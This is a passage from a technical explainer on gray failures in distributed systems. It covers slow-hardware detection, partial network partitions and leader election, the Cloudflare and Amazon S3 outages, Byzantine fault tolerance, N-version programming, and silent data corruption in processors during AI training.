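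### Finding the slow part by comparing it with its peers

ADR works inside one program, but operators also need to find which of thousands of parts is slow. In the 2018 collection, operators pinpointed the faulty hardware within minutes in 1% of cases, hours in 13%, days in 13%, weeks in 11% and months in 17%. The time is unknown for the other 45%. It took weeks or months in about half the cases with a known time. These figures include diagnosis, so they can't be compared with detection times for whole outages. One vendor spent months trying to reproduce a slowdown in a laboratory at sea level, but the hardware slowed down only at high altitude.

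Machines that do the same work can serve as a standard for each other. Panda, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *IASO*, describe a system that Nutanix, a storage company, runs on its customers' clusters. It takes its evidence from the machines that send requests, and works as follows:

1. Every five seconds, each server in a service divides the number of timeouts it has had from each peer by the number of responses.
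2. If there were no timeouts, it lowers that peer's score by about four points. If there were some, it raises the score in proportion, and doubles it when the ratio reaches 10%. Scores run from 1 (healthy) to 100.
3. A central server keeps the scores from the last ten minutes and takes the 30th percentile for each peer. About 70% of the scores must be high before a peer looks slow, so a brief problem does not count.
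4. A program that groups similar values picks out any peer whose score is far from the rest. IASO then restarts that server's copy of the service by default and gives any leadership role to another. It removes at most one server at a time.

A peer that times out on a tenth of its requests reaches the maximum score in 35 seconds, but needs two minutes without a timeout to clear it. Panda and colleagues report more than 25 complete outages from slow components before they introduced IASO and two in the year and a half after. They do not say how long the earlier period was, so the exact improvement is unknown. IASO had nine confirmed false alarms and 232 real cases, which matches the 3.7% false-positive rate (9 out of 241) in the *IASO* slides. The count leaves out alarms where the slowness had gone away by the time engineers looked.

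IASO detects only slowdowns that cause timeouts. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a 10-millisecond delay cut HBase's throughput by 83%, but HBase produced few timeouts until the delay reached 100 milliseconds.

Alibaba does not alter its customers' software, so it could not use IASO directly. *Perseus* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes what the company tried before building its own detector for slow drives. A fixed limit on response time flagged busy drives as slow. Comparing each drive with the median of its neighbours worked better, but tuning took two hours for a cluster of about 300 machines, and the same settings failed on another cluster running the same service on the same drive models.

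Perseus instead models how response time normally varies with the amount of data a drive is handling, and uses this to set an upper limit for each machine. It flags drives that repeatedly exceed the limit for their load as suspects. In ten months it found 304 slow drives among 248,000, slightly more than half of them SSDs and the rest hard disks. After engineers isolated or replaced the drives, the 99th-percentile response time for writes on the affected machines fell by 46%.

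On a test set of 315 confirmed slow drives and about 41,000 normal ones, Perseus had a precision of 0.99, meaning that 99% of the drives it flagged were slow, and a recall of 1.00, meaning that it missed none. The recall covers only known cases, because a slow drive that nobody had noticed would count as normal in the test set. Slow drives were about six times as common in the test set as in the whole fleet. If Perseus wrongly flags normal drives at the same rate everywhere, its precision across the fleet would be about 0.94, which is still high enough to act on. The method doesn't transfer easily. When Lu and colleagues adapted it in 2025 to judge whole systems, it missed even a one-second delay in HBase.

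The measured rate of slow hardware depends on what is counted. The Nutanix cases amount to 1.02% of machines a year, and the Alibaba cases to about 0.15% of drives. Dong and colleagues cite a study of over a million SSDs in which 1.41% were affected within four months. These figures do not contradict one another, but none is a general rate, because the Nutanix figure covers whole machines with many parts each and the studies used different thresholds for slowness.

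### One slow worker in AI training

Training a large AI model divides the calculation among many GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. In the usual synchronous method, each worker calculates its share of a step and then waits until all the workers have combined their results. The calculation needs every worker's share, so a quorum isn't enough, and each step takes as long as its slowest worker.

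The formula for the chance of at least one bad switch also applies to slow machines. If each machine has a 0.1% chance of being slow, a job on 100 machines has a 10% chance of including a slow one, and a job on 1,000 has a 63% chance. If one machine takes 10% longer to finish its share, the 1,000-machine job loses 9% of its speed, equivalent to losing about 90 machines.

Waiting also makes the slow worker hard to find. All the workers finish each step together, so their step times are about the same. A monitor has to measure how long each worker calculates before it starts to wait, and the slow worker waits least. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem at Azure by testing machines separately, but the machines cannot train a model while the tests run. They found enough defective machines to suggest that a large job will often include one unless somebody tests the machines first.

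## What goes wrong when only some machines lose contact with each other?

A machine can work correctly and at full speed but still be useless to some of its peers because the network between them has failed. Engineers call a network fault that separates machines a partition. In a complete partition, the machines fall into two groups with no contact between them. In a partial partition, two groups lose contact with each other while at least one machine, called a bridge node, can still reach both. In a one-way, or simplex, partition, messages pass in only one direction.

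Three machines are enough for a partial partition. A, B and C are all running, and B can exchange messages with both A and C, but A and C cannot exchange messages with each other.

*Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) lists several causes of partial partitions, including misconfigured firewalls, network upgrades, flaky links between switches, and the loss of a link between two data centres that a third can still reach. Google's cloud once had a partial partition without any broken link. It used one mechanism to announce a new virtual machine within its own zone and another to announce it elsewhere. When the second mechanism failed, machines in other zones could not reach the new one. Alkhatib and colleagues found many discussions of partial partitions but no detailed reports on the faults, so it is unclear how common they are. Harald Ng, a researcher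 at KTH in Stockholm, thinks they are more frequent now that networks are often virtual and run on software.

### True observations and false conclusions

In the three-machine example, A gets no reply from C, but B does. Both observations are correct. The conflict begins when a program uses one of them to draw a conclusion about the whole system. A program at A that relies on the fail-stop assumption treats C as crashed and starts a repair, while a program at B continues as normal. Alkhatib and colleagues trace most of the failures they studied to the beliefs that if one machine can reach a service, every machine can, and that if one machine cannot reach a service, it is down.

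Whether the result is a gray failure depends on where the observer runs. If it runs at B and C's users are at A, the observer records C as healthy while the users cannot reach it. If the observer runs at A, it raises a false alarm about C.

Electing a leader through ZooKeeper, a coordination service, can cause a gray failure. Many systems follow the recipe in ZooKeeper's user guide, in which each machine creates a file in ZooKeeper and the machine whose file has the lowest number leads. ZooKeeper deletes a machine's files if its heartbeats stop. If the leader loses contact with its followers but not with ZooKeeper, the followers stop working, but ZooKeeper keeps the leader's file because the heartbeats still arrive. No election takes place until the network recovers. This happened in the message systems ActiveMQ and Kafka. Kafka's developers have since replaced ZooKeeper with their own mechanism,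 partly because ZooKeeper's record of which machines were alive could differ from the cluster's.

Wrongly treating a server as dead can cause data loss. In the database HBase, each server keeps a log of recent changes in the file system HDFS and reports the log's location to a master. If a server loses contact with the master but not with HDFS, the master treats it as dead and hands its logs to another server. The old server is still accepting changes, and if it starts a new log at that moment, the master has no record of that log and its entries are lost.

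Heartbeats can fail to reveal a one-way partition. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) cites a primary server that could send packets but not receive them. Its heartbeats kept reaching the standby server, so the standby never took over and the system hung.

### An election that does not end

Partial partitions damage leader election more often than any other mechanism. Raft, a widely used protocol with which replicas elect a leader and agree on changes, divides time into numbered terms. Each machine has one vote per term and adopts any higher term number it receives in a message. Suppose C is the leader when A and C lose contact.

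1. C's heartbeats reach B but not A, and A's timeout expires.
2. A starts a new term, votes for itself and requests votes from the others. Only B receives the request.
3. B adopts the new term. It votes for A if A's record of past changes is at least as complete as its own, and refuses otherwise.
4. When C next contacts B, the reply carries the higher term number, so C steps down.
5. If B voted for A, A now leads, and C receives no heartbeats and calls the next election. If B refused, C may stand again and win with B's vote, which leaves A where it started.

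The quorum rule still protects the data, because no change takes effect unless B accepts it. But clients cannot write during an election, and the elections keep recurring. They stop if B becomes the leader, since every machine can reach it, but B is unlikely to become a candidate while it receives heartbeats from whichever machine is leading.

In an older version of the database MongoDB, a partial network failure could make leadership pass back and forth between two replicas until the network recovered. This happened in clusters that had two replicas and an arbiter, a process that only votes. When the replicas lost contact with each other but could still reach the arbiter, each in turn called an election and won with the arbiter's vote.

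If a system doesn't number its elections with terms, the bridge node, which can still reach both sides, may vote for both candidates. Alquraan and colleagues reproduced this in the search engine Elasticsearch with three servers. Two of them became leaders at once, and both accepted writes. When the partition ended, one leader stepped down and copied the other's data, which erased every write it had accepted during the partition.

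### Six minutes of fault, six and a half hours of outage

On 2 November 2020, such an election started an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites. Lianza and Snook describe it in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*. After readers objected to the title, a postscript accepted "omission fault" as the better name. The outage affected the dashboard and the programming interface (API) that customers use to manage their settings, but not customers' websites.

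Each rack of servers had two switches, either of which could carry the full load. At 14:43 UTC, one switch began to fail partially. It still ran the protocols that signal to its neighbours that a link is up, but it no longer forwarded all the packets it received. If it had failed completely, its links would have gone down and the servers would have moved all their traffic to the other switch. Instead, each server had trouble with only some of its traffic. Cloudflare's staff immediately received alerts that the switch was not answering pings, but the mechanism that was supposed to route around the fault did not detect it.

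The rack contained one of the three machines in a cluster running etcd, a small store for shared settings that uses Raft. This machine, node 1, lost contact with the leader, node 3, while node 2 could still reach both. From 14:44, node 1 repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while node 2 repeatedly voted for node 3. Under Raft's rules, node 2 likely rejected node 1 because node 1 had missed recent changes. The elections blocked all writes until the switch recovered on its own, six minutes after the fault began.

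Cloudflare's database clusters used etcd to report that their primary database, the copy that accepts writes, was healthy. At 14:45, two clusters could not report this, and the management system automatically promoted a replica in each. Both promotions succeeded without losing data, but a defect in the management system required it to rebuild all the other replicas afterwards. One cluster recovered quickly. The other handled logins for the API and the dashboard, and its new primary was overloaded because the cluster relied on a replica for many of its reads.

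Engineers reduced the load by slowing other work, such as sending emails and distributing security certificates. They also manually redirected the API's read requests to replicas in a second data centre, which helped the API considerably. But users' dashboard sessions could not move between the data centres, so the dashboard got worse, and the engineers moved the login requests back. The rebuild finished at 21:20 and performance returned to normal.

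The outage lasted six hours and 33 minutes, about 65 times as long as the switch fault. At the worst moments, only 75% of API requests succeeded and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than usual. Cloudflare fixed the defect and made at least one database wait longer before promoting a replica. The longer wait is sensible if rebuilding takes hours, but it delays recovery when the primary has really crashed.

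### What the Waterloo studies counted

Alquraan, Alkhatib and their colleagues at the University of Waterloo have studied how often partitions expose serious bugs. Their 2018 study covers all kinds of partition. They took 88 failures from the public bug records of widely used systems and 16 from reports by the testing project Jepsen, and found 32 with their own tool, NEAT, which cuts chosen network connections during a test.

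Complete partitions caused 69% of the 136 failures, partial partitions 29% and one-way partitions 2%. The group then studied partial partitions separately. *Toward a Generic Fault Tolerance Technique for Partial Network Partitioning* (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2020) covers 12 systems, and the 2022 paper extends that work to 13.

| | Alquraan and colleagues (2018) | Alkhatib and colleagues (2022) |
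|---|---|---|
| Kind of partition | All | Partial only |
| Systems | 25 | 13 |
| Failures | 136 | 54 |
| Catastrophic | 80% | 76% |
| Silent | 90% | 82% |
| Possible by isolating a single machine | 88% | 100% |
| Possible with no client requests, or requests to one side only | 64% | 59% |
| Reproducible with three machines | 83% | 76% |
| Due to design flaws | 47% | 59% |

A catastrophic failure crashes the system or breaks its guarantees, for example by losing data. The counts for individual systems give slightly different shares of catastrophic failures, 104 of 136 (76%) and 42 of 54 (78%). Elasticsearch accounts for 17 of the 54 failures, all catastrophic. Without it, the share falls from 78% to 68% (25 of 37).

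In a silent failure, the system gives the user no error or warning. The failure becomes a gray failure only when a user notices the harm, such as missing data.

Design flaws accounted for 47% of the failures from bug records, including those that developers had not yet resolved. Among resolved failures the share was 59%, the same as among fixed bugs in the later study. Design flaws took 205 days to fix on average, compared with 81 days for coding errors.

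Alquraan and colleagues compare their 80% with an earlier study of failures in general, in which only 24% were catastrophic, but they acknowledge that the definitions differ. They also left out low-priority reports and every failure that a simple crash could have caused. The percentages therefore describe serious bugs that partitions expose, not the chance that a given partition does harm. The finding about isolated machines is more useful to operators. Network teams often give low priority to repairing the switch that connects one rack because they expect copies elsewhere to cover for it, but a fault of that size is enough to trigger most of these bugs.

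### Four defences and their costs

A system can do more about a partial partition than about a complete one. Under the CAP theorem, a cluster that has split completely cannot both answer every request and keep its data consistent. In a partial partition, a path still exists between any two machines, so the theorem does not rule out doing both. But the Waterloo group examined nine systems that had added protection against partial partitions, and found that all of them stopped using some working machines or protected only part of the system.

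When a machine in a cluster running the database VoltDB loses contact with another, every machine broadcasts a list of those it can reach, and any machine outside the largest group that can all reach one another shuts itself down. If every copy of some piece of data was on the machines that shut down, the whole cluster stops. This is likely in a large cluster because it stores many pieces of data, and losing all copies of any one piece is enough. Suppose a cluster of 50 machines stores three copies of each piece on machines picked at random, and ten machines shut down. Each piece has a 0.6% chance of losing all three copies, but with 400 pieces, the chance of losing at least one piece is 91%. Alkhatib and colleagues likewise calculated a 90% chance of a complete shutdown when 20% of the machines are isolated.

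Hazelcast, which stores data in memory, uses a similar method, but the surviving group must include the master, so it may not be the largest. The excluded machines either pause or form their own cluster, whose data can then diverge from that of the surviving group.

When a machine running the message system RabbitMQ loses contact with another, it checks whether any of the rest can still reach that machine. If one can, the partition is partial, and the machine either pauses or cuts its links to every machine that can reach the lost one, which makes the partition complete. Cutting the links can produce two inconsistent copies of the data. Pausing can stop nearly the whole cluster, because each machine on either side has lost contact with at least one other. When Alkhatib and colleagues cut one machine off from 13 others in a cluster of 15, leaving the remaining machine connected to both sides,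 12 machines typically paused.

Elasticsearch used the same idea, choosing the live machine with the lowest number as its master. If only the machine with the next-lowest number can still reach the master, that machine does not take over. The others pause because they cannot reach the master, and the master pauses because it cannot reach a majority.

RabbitMQ's guide *Clustering and Network Partitions* now describes several RabbitMQ features as Raft clusters, which elect a new leader on the majority side of a partition. This suits complete partitions, which have at most one majority side. But the three-machine example has two overlapping majorities, A with B and B with C.

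MongoDB and LogCabin, the original implementation of Raft, verify a reported failure before acting on it. A machine joins an election only if it cannot reach the current leader itself. B therefore ignores A's requests as long as C responds, which ends the constant elections but leaves A cut off. The same rule made part of the data unavailable in an early version of Elasticsearch. A server that was copying data to a replica lost contact with it and asked the master for a new replica, but the master ignored the request because it could still reach the old one.

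The remaining approach prevents one side from doing damage. When HBase's master loses contact with a server, it renames the directory that holds the server's data, so the server can no longer write there. MapReduce, Hadoop's system for large jobs, records each finished task in a shared log so that a second machine does not repeat it. Developers have to design such measures separately for every mechanism, and the measures leave working machines idle. In Mesos, which assigns tasks to machines, workers pause when they lose contact with the master. If all the workers lose contact with both the master and its backup, the whole cluster stops.

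### A detour through the bridge

Nifty, the Waterloo group's solution, repairs connections at a layer below the application. A Nifty process on every machine sends a heartbeat to every other machine every 200 milliseconds and treats a connection as broken after three missed heartbeats. Each heartbeat also carries the sender's distance to all the other machines, which a standard routing algorithm uses to find the shortest remaining path. Nifty then changes the hardware address on each packet so that it travels through a bridge node. In the three-machine example, A's packets for C go to B, and B forwards them. The application does not need to handle the failure, provided that Nifty finds the detour before the application's own timeout expires.

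Alkhatib and colleagues tested seven systems with one bridge node and equal numbers of machines on either side. Without Nifty, MongoDB, VoltDB and ActiveMQ stopped completely, HDFS failed almost all writes, and Kafka, RabbitMQ and the messaging part of the data store Redis lost about half their throughput. With Nifty, all seven kept running, and six lost between 2% and 6.7% of their throughput. HDFS lost up to 45%, because it copies each file to several machines and much of that traffic had to cross the single bridge. A modified HDFS that used Nifty's map of the network to keep all copies of new data on one side ran at about its normal speed, but this leaves the copies less widely spread until the partition ends.

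Sending heartbeats between every pair of machines limits how large a cluster can be. A cluster of nine machines sends 360 heartbeats a second, one of 100 sends 49,500, and one of 1,000 would send about five million. Nifty reduced network throughput by 3.5% on 100 machines, and its designers accept that it will not work for clusters of thousands. It also works only within a single data centre.

The tests used clean cuts, which dropped every packet between the two sides. Nifty has more trouble detecting a link that drops only some packets. If a link loses 10% of packets at random, the chance of losing three given heartbeats in a row is one in a thousand, so Nifty would treat the link as sound nearly all the time. Cloudflare's switch dropped only some packets, and the published account does not show whether Nifty would have found the fault.

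### Electing a leader that can do the job

Another solution is to change the election itself. In 2023, Harald Ng of KTH, with Seif Haridi and Paris Carbone, presented Omni-Paxos, a protocol in the Paxos family. Paxos is older than Raft but serves the same purpose, and it uses ballot numbers much as Raft uses terms.

In one case, five servers, A to E, have C as leader, and all the links fail except those to A. C now reaches only A, and two servers out of five are not a quorum, so C can complete no writes. B, D and E cannot win an election because each can collect only its own vote and A's. A could win, but it does not stand because it still receives C's heartbeats. A can tell from the heartbeats that C is running, but not that C has lost contact with a majority, so A is like an observer that misses a gray failure.

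In Omni-Paxos, servers regularly tell one another whether they are quorum-connected, meaning in contact with a majority, and vote only for a candidate that is. In the example, only A qualifies, so it becomes the leader. The protocol also separates elections from the copying of data, so a candidate can win without the most complete record.

Ng and colleagues reported that MultiPaxos, the common form of Paxos with a lasting leader, gets stuck in this case. A team at Penn State with its own implementation disputed this in *Re-evaluation on MultiPaxos under partial network partition from the OmniPaxos paper* (2023). In its tests on five servers, with timeouts of 50, 500 and 5,000 milliseconds, MultiPaxos always elected a new leader and had less downtime than Omni-Paxos. When B, D or E calls an election, its higher ballot number makes A stop responding to C. None of the three can win, so A soon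 stops receiving heartbeats from any valid leader, stands for election and wins. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) likewise argues that a well-designed failure detector is enough.

The dispute seems to depend on whether A still accepts C's heartbeats after promising its support to a higher ballot. If it does, the cluster stays stuck. MongoDB's remedy for constant elections, which prevents needless elections in the three-machine case, can also block a necessary one here. If A ignored every election request while it could reach C, B's request would change nothing, and the cluster would depend on C to detect that it had lost its majority and step down.

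The idea that a leader needs contact with only a majority of machines is older than Omni-Paxos. In *Omega Meets Paxos* (2005), Malkhi, Oprea and Zhou showed how to elect a leader even if no single link stays reliable. Their method works if one machine eventually gets timely replies to each of its messages from f others, where f is the number of failures the system should survive. The f machines may differ from one message to the next.

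*Tight Bounds on Channel Reliability* (2025) recounts proofs from the 1990s that agreement is possible if the machines of some quorum can all reach one another over working connections, directly or through other members, so no machine needs direct contact with a majority. Seven machines in a chain, each in contact only with its neighbours, meet this condition because any four in a row form a majority. But no machine in the chain is in direct contact with more than two others, so none is quorum-connected and Omni-Paxos could not elect a leader. The machines could still agree if they forwarded one another's messages, as Nifty does.

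## Why do practical systems assume that parts crash rather than give false answers?

Raft and Paxos keep replicas consistent when machines crash, slow down or lose contact, but only if every machine that replies follows the protocol. A replica that confirmed a change it had never stored could make the cluster lose that change, even on a perfect network. Methods for tolerating false replies have existed since about 1980, but most cloud systems don't use them. The designers of these systems assume that a faulty part stops responding, although they know this is sometimes untrue.

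### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described the worst kind of fault as a military problem. Divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order, attack or retreat, to his lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors and may send any message to anyone. A solution must meet two conditions:

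1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

In a computer, the generals are processors and the commander is whatever gives them a value, such as a sensor. Connecting all the processors to the same wire does not remove the problem, because a faulty sensor can produce a weak signal that one processor reads as 0 and another as 1.

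Three generals cannot meet both conditions if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which breaks the first condition.

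The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then use it, with each playing the parts of m generals. One traitor among the three would account for at most m traitors in the larger group, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with m traitors therefore takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

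With four generals and at most one traitor, one extra round of messages is enough. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal one holds two correct values out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three values, so they reach the same decision. Handling m traitors takes m + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows very quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, the last round alone takes 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages.

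Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. Lieutenant 2 can no longer misreport the order, and a commander who signs two different orders is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare them. Any number of generals can then cope with any number of traitors. But a loyal general must be able to tell when a message is missing, which requires a limit on message delays and clocks that roughly agree, and large networks don't guarantee either.

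### How many replicas it takes

The same bound follows from counting quorums. Let n be the number of replicas and f the number that may be faulty. A quorum can contain at most n − f replicas, because the faulty ones may never answer and the system would otherwise wait forever. Two quorums of that size share at least

2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. If faulty replicas only crash, one shared member is enough. This requires n − 2f ≥ 1, which gives the 2f + 1 replicas of an ordinary majority system. If faulty replicas may answer falsely, all f of them could be in the overlap, so it must have at least f + 1 members. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

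When f = 1, at most one replica is faulty. With three replicas, suppose A and B confirm a customer's withdrawal, and a later request reads the balance from B and C. C has no record of the withdrawal. This is safe if B can only crash, but if B falsely reports the old balance, C returns the same balance, and the customer can withdraw the money again. With four replicas and quorums of three, any two quorums share two replicas, so at least one correct replica in the later quorum has a record of the withdrawal.

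A silent machine may just be slow, so the f replicas that have not answered may all be healthy while f of those that have answered are faulty. A system on an ordinary network therefore needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, even when its messages are hard to forge.

### Practical Byzantine fault tolerance

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented the first method of this kind that was fast enough for ordinary services and did not depend on timing to keep data correct. One replica, the primary, decides the order of requests, and the others, the backups, check its decisions. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) gives the full protocol, which handles a request as follows:

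1. The primary gives the request a sequence number and sends this assignment to the backups.
2. Each backup checks that it has not already accepted a different request with that number, and tells all the other replicas that it agrees.
3. A replica that has 2f + 1 matching statements, counting the primary's and its own, announces this to all the others.
4. A replica that has 2f + 1 such announcements carries out the request, after all those with lower numbers, and replies to the client.
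5. The client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be correct.

Step 2 prevents a faulty primary from giving two requests the same number. Step 3 ensures that a later primary learns of the decision. If the primary stops, the backups time out and the next replica takes over.

Steps 1 to 3 take 2n(n − 1) messages, because nearly every replica writes to every other one twice. In a system that only has to survive crashes, the leader sends the change to each follower and gets one reply from each, for a total of 2(n − 1) messages.

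| Faults to survive | Crashes only: replicas | Quorum | Messages | False answers: replicas | Quorum | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 84 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 180 |

Batching many requests into one round spreads this overhead across them. In Castro and Liskov's 1999 tests, their replicated file service was 3% slower than a standard one without replicas. In their 2002 tests, with four and seven replicas, it ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than production file services. The extra machines and the complexity are harder to avoid. The journal article takes 64 pages to describe and evaluate the protocol, and a team that runs it has to maintain the code to handle faults it may never see.

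The benefit of Byzantine tolerance also depends on who runs the replicas. A company that owns every machine in a cluster has little reason to expect malicious behavior unless an intruder has taken one over. acolyer (2015), a blogger reviewing the 1999 paper, compares Byzantine tolerance inside a company's own network to adding security to the front door with all the windows open, because such an intruder has other ways to do harm. If the intruder got in through a software flaw, the other replicas probably have the same flaw.

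### Identical software fails identically

The bound of f faulty replicas is useful only if replicas fail independently. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that replication helps little when failures are strongly correlated, and that their method cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas at once. Replicas' answers can be compared only if correct replicas produce the same results from the same requests. A bug that depends only on the request therefore produces the same wrong answer at every replica. Replication helps, however, against bugs that depend on timing, such as Gray's Heisenbugs, because they rarely occur on several machines at once.

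Voting shows how much is at stake. Suppose that three replicas answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are. If they err independently, the probability is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If three replicas each give a wrong answer 5% of the time and always err together, the majority is also wrong 5% of the time. Even if only a fifth of each replica's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as with independent errors.

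An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write each replica's program, an approach known as N-version programming. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

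Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed together. About half of all the faults affected more than one version. Programmers had made the same mistakes without copying from each other. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

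The published counts show that a single version failed on an average of 702 of the million tests. In a group of three versions picked at random, at least two failed together on about 37. Voting among three versions would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 19. That is a useful improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about one test, and the factor would have been more than 600.

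The program was small, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this application. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams work would do little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest has revived now that language models make extra versions easy to produce. However, versions written by the same model may well share its mistakes.

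### Corruption at Amazon S3

Parts do sometimes give false answers without any attacker. Amazon S3, a widely used storage service, had a serious outage on 20 July 2008 because of a few damaged messages. Its servers used gossip to track which of them were working, meaning that each server passed on its status information whenever it contacted another. AWS's *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) explains that each damaged message had one wrong bit but was still readable, so the servers accepted the false information and spread it.

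Error rates began to climb at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers reduced the load on the system, but this did not help. An hour after the start, they found that servers were spending almost all their time sending each other gossip messages. They then stopped all communication between servers, cleared the system's record of its own state and restarted it in stages. Service in the United States returned to normal at 4:58 p.m. This was an open failure because alarms sounded immediately, but none of them identified the messages as the cause.

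Losing a few gossip messages would have done no harm, since other servers would have supplied the same information. S3 was designed to tolerate servers that stopped sending messages, but its thousands of correct machines could not protect it against false information that they all accepted.

A month earlier, S3 had a corruption problem that fits the definition of gray failure better. *Amazon S3 Issues* (Miller, 2008) reports that a single load balancer, while under load, damaged some of the data that passed through it and stayed in service for 36 hours. Customers who checked their files with checksums, short codes computed from the data, could see the errors, but the evidence had not reached the people who could remove the machine. Amazon promised afterwards to log such requests better so that it could look for unusual error rates, as the trade publication Data Center Knowledge reported.

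### Processors that miscalculate

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) traces silent data corruption at Google to "mercurial cores", processor cores that occasionally miscalculate. Google found a few of them per several thousand machines. Meta has reported finding hundreds of defective processors after testing hundreds of thousands of machines.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports defects in 3.61 of every 10,000 processors at Alibaba. An extended version covers more than a million processors. The blog zedware, in *Slient Data Corruption*, gives the figure as 3.61%, apparently from misreading the "per ten thousand" sign. That would be one processor in 28, far above the rates at Google and Meta.

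Tests before the processors entered service found 3.262 of the 3.61 defective processors per 10,000, and regular tests afterwards found the other 0.348. The second number matters more to users because those processors were already doing real work. If defects are independent, a cluster of 10,000 processors that passed the initial tests has a 29% chance of containing at least one that regular tests will later find defective. The three companies count different things (cores per machine, or whole processors), but all the rates are around one in a thousand or lower, and none includes defects that the tests missed.

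Training a large AI model exposes a calculation to silent corruption for weeks. Because the workers share their results, one wrong number can enter every copy of the model, and comparing the copies afterwards won't reveal the error because they all match. In its first report on the Gemini models, in late 2023, Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent corruption, or one every nine days. These are only the cases that engineers recognised. Most of the other interruptions came from hardware faults that produced explicit errors.

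### Cheaper partial defences

Most operators protect against particular false answers instead of all possible ones. They usually do this by rejecting a false answer so that it becomes a missing one, which systems built for crashes can already handle. After the July outage, AWS added checksums to S3's internal state messages so that servers would log and reject damaged ones. S3 had previously used checksums for customers' files but not for these messages.

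A check works best when it runs end to end, from the program that creates the data to the program that uses it. Network connections have their own checksum, but Jones (2008), in *TCP Checksums Are Not Enough*, warns that it can easily miss errors. It also protects data only between two machines. If a load balancer damages a file in its memory, it will send the damaged file on with a correct network checksum.

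End-to-end checks can detect damaged data, but recovering it takes another copy. Tarsnap, a backup service, stored its customers' data on S3 and had its client program sign every archive. Tarsnap's operator wrote in Daemonology's *Amazon S3 data corruption* (2008) that, because of these signatures, corruption could not have gone completely unnoticed, but the customer would have been unable to restore the archive.

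Checksums don't help when a processor miscalculates before the checksum is computed, because the wrong result gets a valid checksum. Repeating the calculation helps only if another core does it. Hochschild and colleagues describe a core that made the same mistake when it encrypted data as when it decrypted it. The errors cancelled out, so a test on that core passed, but any other core that decrypted the data got gibberish. Running everything twice would double the computation, so operators mostly reserve it for critical calculations and test the processors for faults.

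A processor typically gets only a few hours of testing at its manufacturer and at best a couple of days at the company that assembles the server, according to Meta (2022). Meta therefore continues testing in its data centres. It takes each machine out of production for a thorough test about every six months, and it also runs brief tests alongside the machine's normal work, a method called ripple testing. A Meta engineer told Data Center Knowledge that the brief tests would find 70% of corruptions within 15 days, and that only the thorough tests could find the rest. If a defect that only a thorough test can find appears at a random time, the processor will on average produce occasional wrong results for about three months before its next thorough test.

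When training its Gemini AI models, Google made calculations exactly repeatable so that engineers could rerun a suspicious step and find the chip that produced a different result. In *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, Wang and Zhang consider existing defences against faulty processors inefficient, partly because they rely on assumptions that do not match how data centres operate.

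### Where Byzantine tolerance is in use

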